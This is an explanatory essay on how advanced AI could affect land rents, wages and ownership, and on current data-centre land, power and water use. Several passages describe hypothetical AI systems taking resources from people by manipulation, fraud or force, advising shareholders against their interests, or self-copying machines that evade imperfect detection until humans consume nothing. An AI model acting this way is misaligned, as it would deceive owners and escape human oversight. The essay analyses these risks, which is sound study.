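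Suppose there are 10 units of the basic resource, 4 of them go into automated goods, and people want to spend as much on housing as on the other 6. The rent is then worth 6 units. If automation halves the cost of the goods and people buy the same quantity, the goods take only 2 units and the rent rises to 8. But if people buy three times as much because the price is lower, the goods take 6 units and the rent falls to 4. According to Song, rent therefore rises only if total spending on automated goods falls.

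This is a useful warning against assuming that cheap goods automatically mean expensive land. But in Song's model, people enjoy land directly, as they would a house with a view, and machines don't use it to produce anything. The model therefore leaves out the buyers this argument is about, AI systems that want land for uses such as solar panels. The paper also needs independent checking. Song used generative AI extensively for the derivations, and according to the paper's disclosure, the human authors had yet to do a final check of the proofs.

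There is little direct evidence that AI has raised rents. In 2018, Korinek saw possible early signs in rising pay for programmers and rising land prices in Silicon Valley, and in labour's falling share of income. Programmers are a poor example because AI could do their work more cheaply. Silicon Valley land fits the theory better, but building restrictions also make it expensive.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says that technological progress has significantly raised the returns to land over recent decades. It relies on Korinek's later work for this claim, so it is not independent support, and its own model leaves out land and energy.

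### How long could wages hold up?

Automation has a long history of raising wages, and many economists expect this to continue. *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) contrasts two views of AI. One is that AI is just the latest wave of automation, which will destroy some jobs and create others. The other is that AI will replace people in thinking, the last activity in which they have a comparative advantage over machines.

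Matthew Barnett takes the second view but doesn't expect wages to fall straight away. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new kinds of work that people might invent.

Barnett describes two opposing effects on wages in the early years of AGI. AI workers might multiply faster than the equipment that workers need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. If billions of AI workers had to share today's factories and roads, each extra worker would add little, and human wages would crash. But AGI could also speed up construction and research. Faster research could mean faster innovation, to which Barnett, like Tabarrok, attributes past wage growth.

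With land's share of output at 10%, it would take little innovation to keep output per worker from falling as labour and equipment grew. If the numbers of workers and machines and the amount of equipment all doubled on the same land, output would rise by 87%, and output per worker would fall by about 7%. Technology would have to improve by about 7% to make up for this. Even if labour and equipment grew a thousandfold, technology would only have to become twice as productive. So wages could plausibly rise for a while, even if AI systems multiplied quickly.

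But Barnett argues that innovation must eventually run out. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology approaches its physical limits, it can no longer offset the shortage of land and energy, and each additional AI worker pushes wages down.

In an economy of humans, wages below subsistence would eventually rise, because workers would die and labour would become scarce. Barnett points out that with AGI, wages could instead fall until they only just covered the energy an AI needs to do the same work. He expects this to be less than a person needs, since an AI doesn't get tired or lose concentration, and so would get more done with the same energy even on hardware no more efficient than a brain.

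Korinek's wage formula describes this situation. Wages can exceed the limit it sets only while machine makers are still catching up with demand, because higher wages make it more profitable to build machines that do the same work.

Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance that they will before 2125. These are personal judgements, not the output of a model. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer humans and a period when people don't trust AI to manage things. He thinks many readers will find the figure for 2045 alarmingly high, but he considers it somewhat low.

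The physical limits support the later figure less than they might seem to, because they show only that growth must stop within tens of thousands of years, not within a century. Barnett himself thinks we are still far from those limits. For wages to collapse by 2125, either AGI would have to use up most of the possible inventions very quickly, or AI workers would have to multiply much faster than everything else. He doesn't estimate how likely either is.

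His forecast also covers only wages. He is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have income from investments, government support or charity. But he warns that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, which would make low wages much more dangerous.

### The fixed resource in Korinek and Suh

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages might change year by year. It divides human work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. Machines can do the simplest tasks today and take on harder ones each year, while people concentrate on the rest.

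Wages stay high as long as there are too few people for the tasks that only people can do. Suppose there are nine units of equipment for every worker, and one unit can do as much as one person. When machines can do 90% of the tasks, the equipment covers those tasks exactly as well as people cover the other 10%. If machines can do more than 90%, there are more people than the remaining tasks require, so some people have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of equipment earns.

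More equipment raises this threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In the version without a fixed resource, it can. In one scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never reach the hardest ones, and output and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century. In the scenarios where machines learn every task within 5 or 20 years, wages collapse.

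Korinek and Suh then add a fixed resource, M, which stands for minerals or matter but can also represent land, space or sunlight. They exclude chips and chip factories because people can build more of both, though these may be the tightest bottleneck for some time. They think matter or energy in general may be the scarcest resource in the long run. As in Korinek's earlier model, the owners of the fixed resource receive a constant share of output.

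This resource makes the outlook for workers worse even when its share is only 10%. In the scenario where wages would otherwise rise forever, they peak after about 10 years, and human labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years, even though there are always some tasks that only people can do.

This is because a fixed resource limits how much equipment is worth having. Each new factory or robot has to share the same minerals and land, so at some point another one isn't worth building. But machines continue to learn new tasks after that point, and eventually they can do enough of them to pass the threshold.

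The wage then settles at the return investors need on a unit of equipment, which has to cover wear and tear and compensate them for waiting. This is Korinek's 2018 formula with the investor's required return in place of upkeep. The figures of 10 and 25 years come from a simulation with assumed values, so they aren't a forecast, but they show that a resource can hurt workers badly without being a large part of the economy.

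Faster research could raise wages instead. In another version of the model, machines also automate research, and output and wages both grow at an accelerating rate, even after human labour is no longer scarce. Korinek and Suh think that fixed resources would eventually hold back both production and research, but they don't model fixed resources and automated research together. Their paper therefore doesn't show how long Barnett's early period of rising wages would last.

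They also calculate that if a government slowed automation to keep human labour scarce, again assuming no fixed resource, wages could keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but it would eventually forgo almost 100% of what it could have produced.

### Restrepo's model without land

The most reassuring result about wages comes from the economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), which finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much after AGI as before it. His main model has no fixed resource. Only computing power and human skill are scarce, and computing power grows without limit. He counts the energy machines need for physical work as part of computing power, so energy grows without limit too.

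In this model, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to do her job. If replacing her takes 100 units and each unit can earn $1 an hour elsewhere, no employer will pay her more than $100 an hour. As computing power becomes more abundant, the value of a unit falls, but not to zero, because no other input runs short. So her wage levels off while the economy keeps growing.

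Labour's share of total income would therefore shrink towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. Even billions of brains would add almost nothing to that total.

He argues that total wages wouldn't fall, because workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce everything there as they did before. They would earn their old wages, so if the AGI economy paid them less as a group, the zone would increase total output. In a competitive market, somebody would already have set it up.

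But the zone would need land. In Korinek's example, 6.25 people working on their own produced 2.5 units a year. After machines arrive, renting all the land also takes 2.5 units a year. If the workers rented all of it to recreate their old economy, the rent would equal everything they produced. They would do best by renting a quarter of the land, which would leave each of them 0.1 units, the same as they would earn working for an employer.

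Restrepo acknowledges that the logic breaks down if the economy also depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. How far AGI can expand that supply matters a great deal, because Korinek and Suh found that even a resource with a 10% share of output could end wage growth.

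Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are more doubtful in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. They note that scarce inputs such as rare earth minerals might still limit growth after AGI, and that his results would require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, so further automation could leave workers worse off than they are now, even if they end up better off than they would be with no automation. They add that if shareholders of AI companies gained enough political power, workers might be paid less than their marginal product.

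In a footnote, Restrepo gives a weaker result that holds even when land is scarce, which is that the sum of wages and rents would still rise. This is true in Korinek's example, where total wages for the same 6.25 people fall from 1.25 to 0.625, but the sum of wages and rent rises from 2.5 to 3.125.

Restrepo concludes that AGI can't make us collectively worse off, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true as long as people keep their land. But many people own no land, only their labour, and their income in this example is cut in half.

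## Would ownership of land pass from humans to AI systems?

When machines raised the rent on the wheat farm from 30 to 95 tonnes a year, the family that owned it became richer. A higher rent makes land worth more to buyers, but also to the owner, who gives up that rent by selling. If the buyer and owner expect the same rents and care equally about the future, the buyer will pay at most what the land is already worth to the owner, so neither gains from a sale.

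A buyer who can make better use of the land doesn't need to own it, since the owner can lease it out and collect the higher rent. For a sale to happen, the two must differ in some other way. The owner may be less patient than the buyer, short of cash, or unable to pay a tax. She may also lose the land through fraud or force.

Korinek drew up a similar list in 2018. Within a market economy, machines could gain resources by starting with some, or by being more productive or more patient. Outside the market, they could use superior intelligence or brute force. He gave computer viruses as an example and noted that an entity doesn't have to be conscious to absorb resources.

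### Patient buyers

Suppose a plot brings in 100 a year forever. Its owner discounts the future at 5% a year, so 105 next year is worth as much to her as 100 today. A constant payment that never ends is worth the payment divided by the discount rate, so she values the plot at 100/0.05, or 2,000. A buyer who discounts at 3% values it at 100/0.03, or about 3,333. Any price in between leaves both better off by their own standards, so she sells.

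About two-thirds of the difference between the owner's valuation of 2,000 and the buyer's 3,333 comes from rents due more than thirty years from now. Many owners won't live to collect those rents, while a company or an AI system might. The difference widens if both expect the rent to rise. If it grows 2% a year, the plot is worth 100/(0.05 − 0.02) = 3,333 to the owner and 100/(0.03 − 0.02) = 10,000 to the buyer. Rising rents alone don't cause a sale, but they increase the effect of differences in patience.

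The seller's future income depends on what she does with the money. Suppose competition among patient buyers pushes the price up to 3,333. The same buyers will bid up other investments until those also yield about 3%, so if she reinvests everything, she still gets about 100 a year. If she spends 1,333 and invests the rest, she gets about 60. If she spends it all, she has neither land nor income. Reinvesting everything is still a risk, because if the rent on her old plot triples, her 100 a year will rent only a third of it. She can reduce that risk by buying shares in companies that own land.

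AI buyers may not be more patient than human landowners. A company whose shareholders want dividends may care less about the distant future than a family that has farmed the same land for generations, and an AI system's patience would depend on its goals.

But spending wealth too quickly would hurt families more than it does now. Today, the children of someone who wastes a fortune can earn a living and save again. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that once machines can do all work and people earn no wages, a family could essentially never recover. They expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and suggest that governments might even have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

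### Living costs and taxes

An owner may have to sell because she can't otherwise pay for food. For example, a household might own the plot it lives on, which would rent for 10 a year and is worth 200 at an interest rate of 5%. Its wages used to cover its other expenses, but they have fallen and now leave it 20 short each year. If it borrows the difference at 5%, its debt reaches 200 after about eight years, and the lender can take the plot. If it instead sells the plot at the start and rents it back, the money also runs out after about eight years.

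If AI buyers want this plot and push its rent up to 30, the household can rent it out, move to a similar home somewhere cheaper for 10, and use the remaining 20 to cover its shortfall. High rents let these owners keep their land, as long as cheap homes exist elsewhere. Owners whose land is in low demand are the most likely to have to sell.

Many people could own nothing that automation would make more valuable. In the United States, about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will make cheap houses more valuable. These houses aren't used to make computers, robots or energy, and most of their price usually reflects the building or the people nearby rather than the land. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. About a quarter of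 Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have nothing to sell.

Taxes can also put pressure on owners. Suppose a government takes a fifth of what each plot could earn in rent, whether or not the owner rents it out. If that rent rises from 100 to 1,000, the tax rises from 20 to 200. An owner who rents out the plot keeps 800 and is much better off, but a pensioner who grows vegetables on it has no extra cash. She could pay the tax by renting out a fifth of the garden. If she can't divide the plot, she may have to move out and rent out all of it, but she can still own it.

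A tax can force an owner who rents out her land to give it up only if the tax exceeds the rent. Trammell and Patel point out that nobody would then want to own the land. That would include AI buyers, unless the tax exempted AI companies.

### When AI-held wealth grows faster

AI could also come to hold most of the world's wealth without buying anything from people. If people started with 99% of all wealth and theirs grew by 3% a year while AI-held wealth grew by 10%, AI would hold more than half after about 70 years.

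| Years from now | Human wealth | AI-held wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 35 | 279 | 28 | 91% |
| 70 | 784 | 790 | 50% |
| 105 | 2,206 | 22,194 | 9% |
| 140 | 6,207 | 623,700 | 1% |

The shares are equal after about 70 years, and after about 140 years people have only 1% of the wealth. Yet human wealth has grown throughout, and nobody has had to sell any land, because the AI-held wealth could consist entirely of things that didn't exist at the start, such as new chips, robots and factories.

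The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If AI-held wealth grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, it would take about 240 years to catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. Any difference in growth would then have to come from spending. Everyone might earn 10% a year, but people might spend 7% of their wealth each year while AI systems reinvest everything they earn.

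Trammell and Patel doubt that all investors will earn equal returns, because some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025.

If people kept all the land, their wealth could hardly keep growing at only 3% once land for AI production became scarce. Rents would rise with demand, as they do in Korinek's model, where landowners always receive the same share of output. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income now goes to natural resources, not counting urban land. They think this share may stay low for a long time but would presumably approach 100% if people eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

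Selling land might be riskiest well before land becomes scarce. For decades, land could look like a poor investment next to shares in AI companies. Owners who sold during that time and spent the money would have nothing left when rents rose sharply, and the land would belong to buyers who had been willing to wait.

The blogger Beren argues in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* that owners tend to lose their position when the economy changes. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of the wealth and controlled politics. It could have kept its lead by financing the factories and railways, but most of the growth went to new firms. Many of these firms started small and reinvested their own profits, so outside investors never got a large stake. Beren expects people to have the same trouble investing in an AI economy, because the most valuable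 kinds of assets may not exist yet.

One reader replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another that hardly any of the old landowning class can still live on rents. Neither had good figures. The comparison also fits Moravec's argument poorly, because the aristocrats fell behind when factories became more important than land. In Moravec's scenario, AI can build any number of factories, but land runs short. The aristocrats' experience is a better guide to the decades before that shortage.

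### AI companies with human shareholders

An AI buyer may be a company whose shareholders are people, or an AI system that holds property for itself. When such a company buys the plot that earns 100 a year, it becomes the owner and the rent goes to its shareholders. Humans as a whole lose nothing, but the shareholders may be few and rich.

According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the poorer half own 1%. If the company's ownership followed the same pattern and the company paid out all its rent, the richest 1% would receive 54 of the 100 and the poorer half would receive 1. Many AI companies are still private, and Trammell and Patel think ownership of such firms is even more concentrated.

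Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become more concentrated. Until now, a shortage of workers has limited concentration. When the rich build more factories, each factory earns less because there are too few people to run it, and wages rise. Once robots can run the factories, the shortage no longer has this effect, and people who save more than others own a larger share every year. Almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to their heirs, and specifically to those who saved the most and took the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, could prevent extreme inequality.

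Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines their claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that such a tax would then be essentially the only remedy. The first matters for land because fewer people would have to sell their land to live if they could still earn a decent living from work.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but objects that they assume people will remain the main owners of capital and keep control of their own decisions. He also minds inequality less than they do. He says he would gladly let somebody else own a galaxy if he had a thousand times his present wealth and no longer aged. People without capital would still need help, but he thinks a very small tax could pay for it if people could still collect one.

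Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom Zvi quotes, finds it implausible that AI could become so capable and still obey the property laws of 2025. Trammell and Patel's essay is persuasive about how wealth would be divided among people if people kept it, but gives little reason to think they would.

Human shareholders could also lose control of a company while keeping their shares. Suppose AI systems run a company, advise its board and reinvest all its profits in more computing power. The shareholders become richer on paper every year but never receive a dividend. They could vote for one, but they might rely on AI advice when deciding how to vote. This would fall under Korinek's category of gains through superior intelligence. One of Beren's readers observed that people who own capital can still be talked into bad deals.

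### AI systems that own property for themselves

If an AI system owns land for its own purposes, no person has a claim on the rent. Zvi expects that once the law allows this, AI systems will end up with all the capital, because the systems that somebody has told to seek the highest returns will get them. Such a system could also reinvest everything it earned, apart from its upkeep. But he thinks a law against AI ownership would make it very hard for AI systems to do business.

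Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that letting AI systems own property would make humans safer, because the AI systems would have something to lose in a revolt. Any owner who helped seize another group's property would also have to worry about losing their own next. Property rights for AI systems might protect human owners from theft, but they would not stop AI systems from outbidding humans, and they would speed up a peaceful transfer of ownership.

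Another of Beren's readers thought people could keep most of their capital, even if AI systems with other goals were free to compete, as long as people had equally capable AI systems that reliably served them. In Beren's comparison, this would be like an aristocracy that owned 90% of the capital and had the complete loyalty of 90% of the industrialists and workers. Such an aristocracy would have had no trouble finding the right factories to invest in. People with such AI systems wouldn't lose their share through bad advice, but they could still lose it by spending too much.

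### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people keep legal ownership but lose everything else. People own all the companies and all the electricity, which is in fixed supply. Each company runs one machine, which has to be replaced after each round of production. The machine's software determines how much of its output goes into building new machines, and the rest goes into goods for people. Every new machine inherits the software of the machine that built it.

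The machine that serves people best builds exactly one replacement and then makes consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a machine that builds 1.1 replacements on average. If buyers can't tell the two kinds apart, both get the same amount of electricity. The number of faulty machines then grows by 10% each round, while the number of normal machines stays the same.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can prevent this. Faulty machines sell for nothing, so a company that owns one loses money by letting it build more. The company therefore gives it less electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that an economy with perfect information can stay efficient.

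They then assume that buyers see only an imperfect measurement of how many machines the seller's machine built. Suppose the measurement is never off by more than 0.1, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that size. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so buyers can destroy every machine that comes with a higher reading. A machine that builds 1.1 copies gives a reading above 1.1 half the time, so an average of 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 copies survive and its line dies out. A machine that builds 1.01 copies gives such a reading only 0.5% of the time, so an average of 1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005 copies survive and its line grows.

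More accurate measurement doesn't solve the problem. If the error never exceeded 0.01, the machine with 1.01 copies would die out, but one with 1.0001 copies would still spread. As the number of extra copies shrinks, the chance of detection falls faster than the advantage does, so a machine with a small enough advantage always spreads.

Ely and Szentes find only one stable outcome, in which machines build only more machines and people consume nothing. People still own every company and all the electricity, but both are worthless because neither produces anything people can use. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that in a competitive market nobody could have more without somebody else having less.

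The theorem shows where the economy would settle, but not how long this would take. If one machine in a million built 1.01 copies, its descendants would need about 2,800 rounds to become as numerous as the normal machines. Reducing the maximum measurement error from 0.1 to 0.01 would make the fastest-growing faulty machines spread about a hundred times more slowly.

The assumption about inheritance is also doubtful, because a manufacturer could install software from a master copy instead of letting each machine pass on its own software. That would stop copying errors from accumulating, although it wouldn't help if AI systems had written a faulty master copy.

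Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, notes that people in the model can respond only by destroying faulty machines they detect. It suggests that better contracts between owners and machines might work, and that rising costs could slow the copying. People in the model can also cut off a machine's power. No single company has a reason to do this to machines that look normal, but a government would have one if it saw food disappearing from the shops. The model does show that human ownership and competitive markets are not enough by themselves to keep production serving people.

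### A small share of a vast economy

Seth Herd asked Salib and Goldstein, who propose letting AI systems own property, whether those systems would soon own everything. Salib accepted that they might own almost everything, but argued that people could still be very rich. He compared people to South Korea and AI to the United States. The average American is richer, but trade with the United States helped make South Koreans rich too, including those who export nothing. Salib said that even a small share of a vast enough economy would make people immensely wealthy by today's standards, though he added that nothing guaranteed this outcome.

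If the economy grew 10,000-fold and people kept 1% of it, they would have 100 times as much as the whole world has today. They could buy plenty of anything factories can make, such as cars and medicine, because they wouldn't have to compete with AI systems for a fixed supply.

How much land people can buy depends on their share of total spending, however large that total is. Suppose all the farmland in a valley is for sale, and it could feed 1,000 people. If people have 1% of the money and AI buyers spend the same fraction of theirs on land, people get 1% of the valley, enough to feed 10. Better farming might let that land feed 100. If people spent half their money on land and AI buyers spent 5%, people would still get only about 9% of the valley.

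Salib's answer therefore fails if AI production needs the land and energy that keep people alive, as he recognised. He wrote that people might be doomed if covering the whole Earth with solar panels were by far the cheapest way to power AI, but might be fine if fusion reactors in space were nearly as cheap.

It also fails if the economy stops growing while the human share continues to shrink. In the table, people become richer even as their share falls to 1%, because total wealth grows so fast. Once physical limits stop that growth, any further fall in their share makes them poorer. The average can also hide inequality, since people who own nothing don't benefit when humans as a group hold 1% of a vast economy.

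Herd suggested giving property rights to the first AI systems but not to unlimited copies of them, or capping what they can own. A person who already owns enough land to feed herself depends less on such a cap, because she doesn't have to outbid anyone for land. She only needs to cover her taxes and other costs without selling, and to live where courts still enforce her title.

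## How scarce would land, energy and materials be?

If there is enough land and energy for both AI and people, it matters little who can bid more. There is enough of both in 2026. Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, take up a tiny part of the world's land and use less than 2% of its electricity. They have raised prices on some power grids and for some plots of land. Whether people will face wider shortages depends on how fast demand from AI grows and whether new supply keeps up.

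### What data centres use now

TechTarget, a technology publisher, estimates that the world's roughly 10,000 data centres cover 400,000 acres, assuming 40 acres each. That is about 625 square miles, or a thousandth of 1% of the Earth's land. New sites are much bigger. The average data-centre land deal in 2024 was for 224 acres, and Epoch AI measured Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at about 2,700 acres (11 square kilometres).

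Masley, a blogger who defends data centres against many of their critics, expects US data centres to occupy about 1,400 square miles by 2028, nearly all of it open ground around the buildings. This is more than twice TechTarget's figure for the whole world, so at least one of the estimates is probably very inaccurate. Masley adds up to 1,000 square miles for power plants, which brings the total to about 0.08% of the contiguous United States. If solar farms supplied all the power, they might need 5,000 square miles, and the total would still be only about 0.2%.

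Data centres use a larger share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated in *Energy demand from AI* that they used about 1.5% of it in 2024. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025 while total demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so the share is now about 1.7%. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects their consumption to rise from 485 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to 950 billion in 2030, about 3% of the world's total.

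In the United States, data centres already used 4.7% of electricity in 2024. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that this share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. All these figures include data centres that stream films and run online shops, but AI accounts for much of the recent growth. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

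Data centres caused half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, as Paraskova (2026) reported in *Data centers drove half of U.S. power demand growth in 2025*. The IEA's figures imply that they caused only about 8% of the growth worldwide. China accounted for 58% of global growth, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, partly because people there are buying more appliances and electric vehicles.

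Data centres also need water for cooling. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that data centres led to a lasting increase in the water US counties drew from public supplies. According to Masley, though, Amazon used only a small fraction of the region's water for its data centre in Morrow County, Oregon.

### Power bills

The clearest price rises are in PJM, the wholesale power market for 13 US states and Washington DC. PJM pays power stations to promise to be available when needed. This payment rose from $28.92 per megawatt a day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, according to Sherman (2026) in *Data centers and your electric bills*, a post for an Illinois consumer group.

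Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor linked nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres. The monitor also estimates that data centres have cost PJM's 67 million ratepayers about $29 billion over roughly two years, according to Texas Public Radio's *AI data centers* (2026). That is about $215 a year each. Everyone on the grid shares these costs, so Sherman warns that a town can keep a data centre out and still pay more for power.

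Data centres are only one cause, however. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026, and that data centres made up 9% of that total. By these figures, data centres account for about $5 billion, while total costs rose by about $18 billion.

In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled 23 regional electricity markets hour by hour. They estimate that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of them. They expect the national effect to reach 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money is a windfall for power stations that could already produce at less than the market price. Like the family on the wheat farm, their owners gained because demand rose for something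 nobody could quickly supply more of.

Households pay the wholesale price of power only indirectly, through bills that also cover the fixed cost of the grid. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, which works out to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the power itself costs another 5 cents, customers pay 15. A data centre then uses an additional 250 million kilowatt-hours and pushes the price of power up to 6 cents. Grid costs fall to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour because they are spread over more kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 14 cents instead of 15. But if the data centre also requires $50 million a year of new power lines, grid costs rise to 12 cents and everyone pays 18.

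Until recently, data centres seem to have usually made electricity cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that doubling data-centre capacity lowered household rates by 3.5% in US states from 2015 to 2024. Data centres might choose places with cheap power, which would hide any tendency to raise prices, so the researchers used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables follow these highways and attract data centres, but an 80-year-old road plan should have little direct effect on power prices. In California, rates rose by 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of the cost of wildfires.

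Their study period ends before PJM's record auction prices took effect, and they warn that the result may not hold for today's much larger sites if the grid can't expand cheaply enough. Alvarez and colleagues studied counties rather than states and found that data centres do raise electricity prices, but only after some time. The consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Berkeley Lab study in which growing demand generally didn't coincide with higher rates, except in PJM.

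Future effects could be larger. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled all 371 data centres announced in Texas. In one representative case, household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. New gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. The effect on the overall cost of living looks small by comparison. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, expect data centres to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to US inflation in 2030.

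Noah Smith worries that AI owners could bid up the price of energy. There is already some evidence for this in the part of the eastern United States served by the grid operator PJM, but even there people can still afford electricity.

### Land and house prices

American farmland costs $4,500 an acre on average, according to the USDA. Its price rose by 3.4% in 2026 and has risen by nearly 44% since 2020, as Munch reports in *Farmland Values Climb to New Highs as Cash Rents Hold Near Records*. Data centres are unlikely to explain much of this because they use so little land, though Munch sees development and energy projects adding to prices in many local markets. But in the Chicago Federal Reserve's part of the Midwest, farmland values fell 3.7% after inflation in the year to mid-2026, according to Farm Policy News' *Inflation-Adjusted Midwest Farmland Values Fall Most Since 2016*.

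Companies pay far more for some plots. An appraiser in RFD-TV's *Data Centers Reshape Farmland Values Across the Southeast* said that some data-centre land reaches $250,000 to $1 million an acre, depending on its infrastructure. This is 55 to 220 times the national average for farmland. Much of the premium is probably for the nearby power lines and fibre-optic cable, which companies can extend to other plots. High prices for well-connected plots are therefore weak evidence that land in general is running short.

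Studies of house prices disagree, partly because they compare different areas:

- Alvarez and colleagues found lasting increases across whole counties. They compared places where terrain and old transport routes had made fibre-optic cable easy to lay with places where it was harder.
- Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* puts the increase at 2% to 5%.
- George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) describes higher prices close to data centres in northern Virginia, but this is only a correlation. Data centres and expensive homes may both be there because of good infrastructure.
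- The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* mentions a national study in which the largest data centres lowered the price of nearby homes by 6.8%.
- National Association of Realtors' *Is There a Data Center Effect on Real Estate* cites an analysis by the property site Realtor.com that found no measurable effect.

A data centre can raise home prices across a county by bringing in business, while its noise lowers them nearby. For tenants, it also matters whether wages rise, and the two county-level studies disagree on this. Alvarez and colleagues found higher wages, but Brookings found no effect. If Brookings is right, homeowners gain from data centres while tenants pay more rent out of the same income.

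### What nobody can make more of

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides what an AI economy would need into things that people or machines can reproduce and things they can't. Chips are reproducible, as in his model with Suh, and so are robots, but land is not. Energy and raw materials such as rare earths are also in limited supply, though people keep finding better ways to get at them. He thinks matter or energy may eventually be the only limit left. He also raises the possibility that computers, robots and human labour will become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food.

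By this test, most of what AI companies are short of today is reproducible. The IEA lists shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and memory chips. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the agency expects the memory chip shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. These shortages can make power expensive for years, but they give manufacturers a reason to expand production, whereas higher prices can't increase the supply of land.

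Land and energy limits are still very far away, but fast growth could reach them within a lifetime. Masley estimates that generating 450 TWh a year takes 1,500 to 2,000 square miles of solar panels. The table uses the middle of that range and assumes that solar farms on land power all data centres and that data centres' electricity consumption keeps growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025.

| Years after 2025 | Electricity use (TWh a year) | Share of the Earth's land under panels |
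|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 0.003% |
| 26 | 29,000 | 0.2% |
| 50 | 1.2 million | 8% |
| 60 | 6 million | 40% |
| 65 | 13 million | 89% |

After 26 years, data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world does now, yet their panels would cover only 0.2% of the land. Most of the land would be covered in the last 15 years. Growth would probably slow long before then, so this isn't a forecast. At 3% growth a year, covering the land with panels would take about 350 years. But in Moravec's scenario machines build more machines, and a shortage of land wouldn't slow them down until near the end.

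### Can new supplies arrive first?

Building upwards saves floor space, but AI needs very little of it. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. AI needs land to collect sunlight for power, and a tower can't collect more sunlight without shading its neighbours. A farm in a tower has a similar problem, because its lamps need power from solar panels elsewhere.

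Higher crop yields would help more, because people could grow the same food on less land. Even at current yields, the United States could spare a lot of farmland. Masley's figures imply that the country uses about 48,000 square miles to grow crops for ethanol, a motor fuel. Solar panels on that land could generate about 12,000 TWh a year, three times the country's total electricity use, without displacing food crops.

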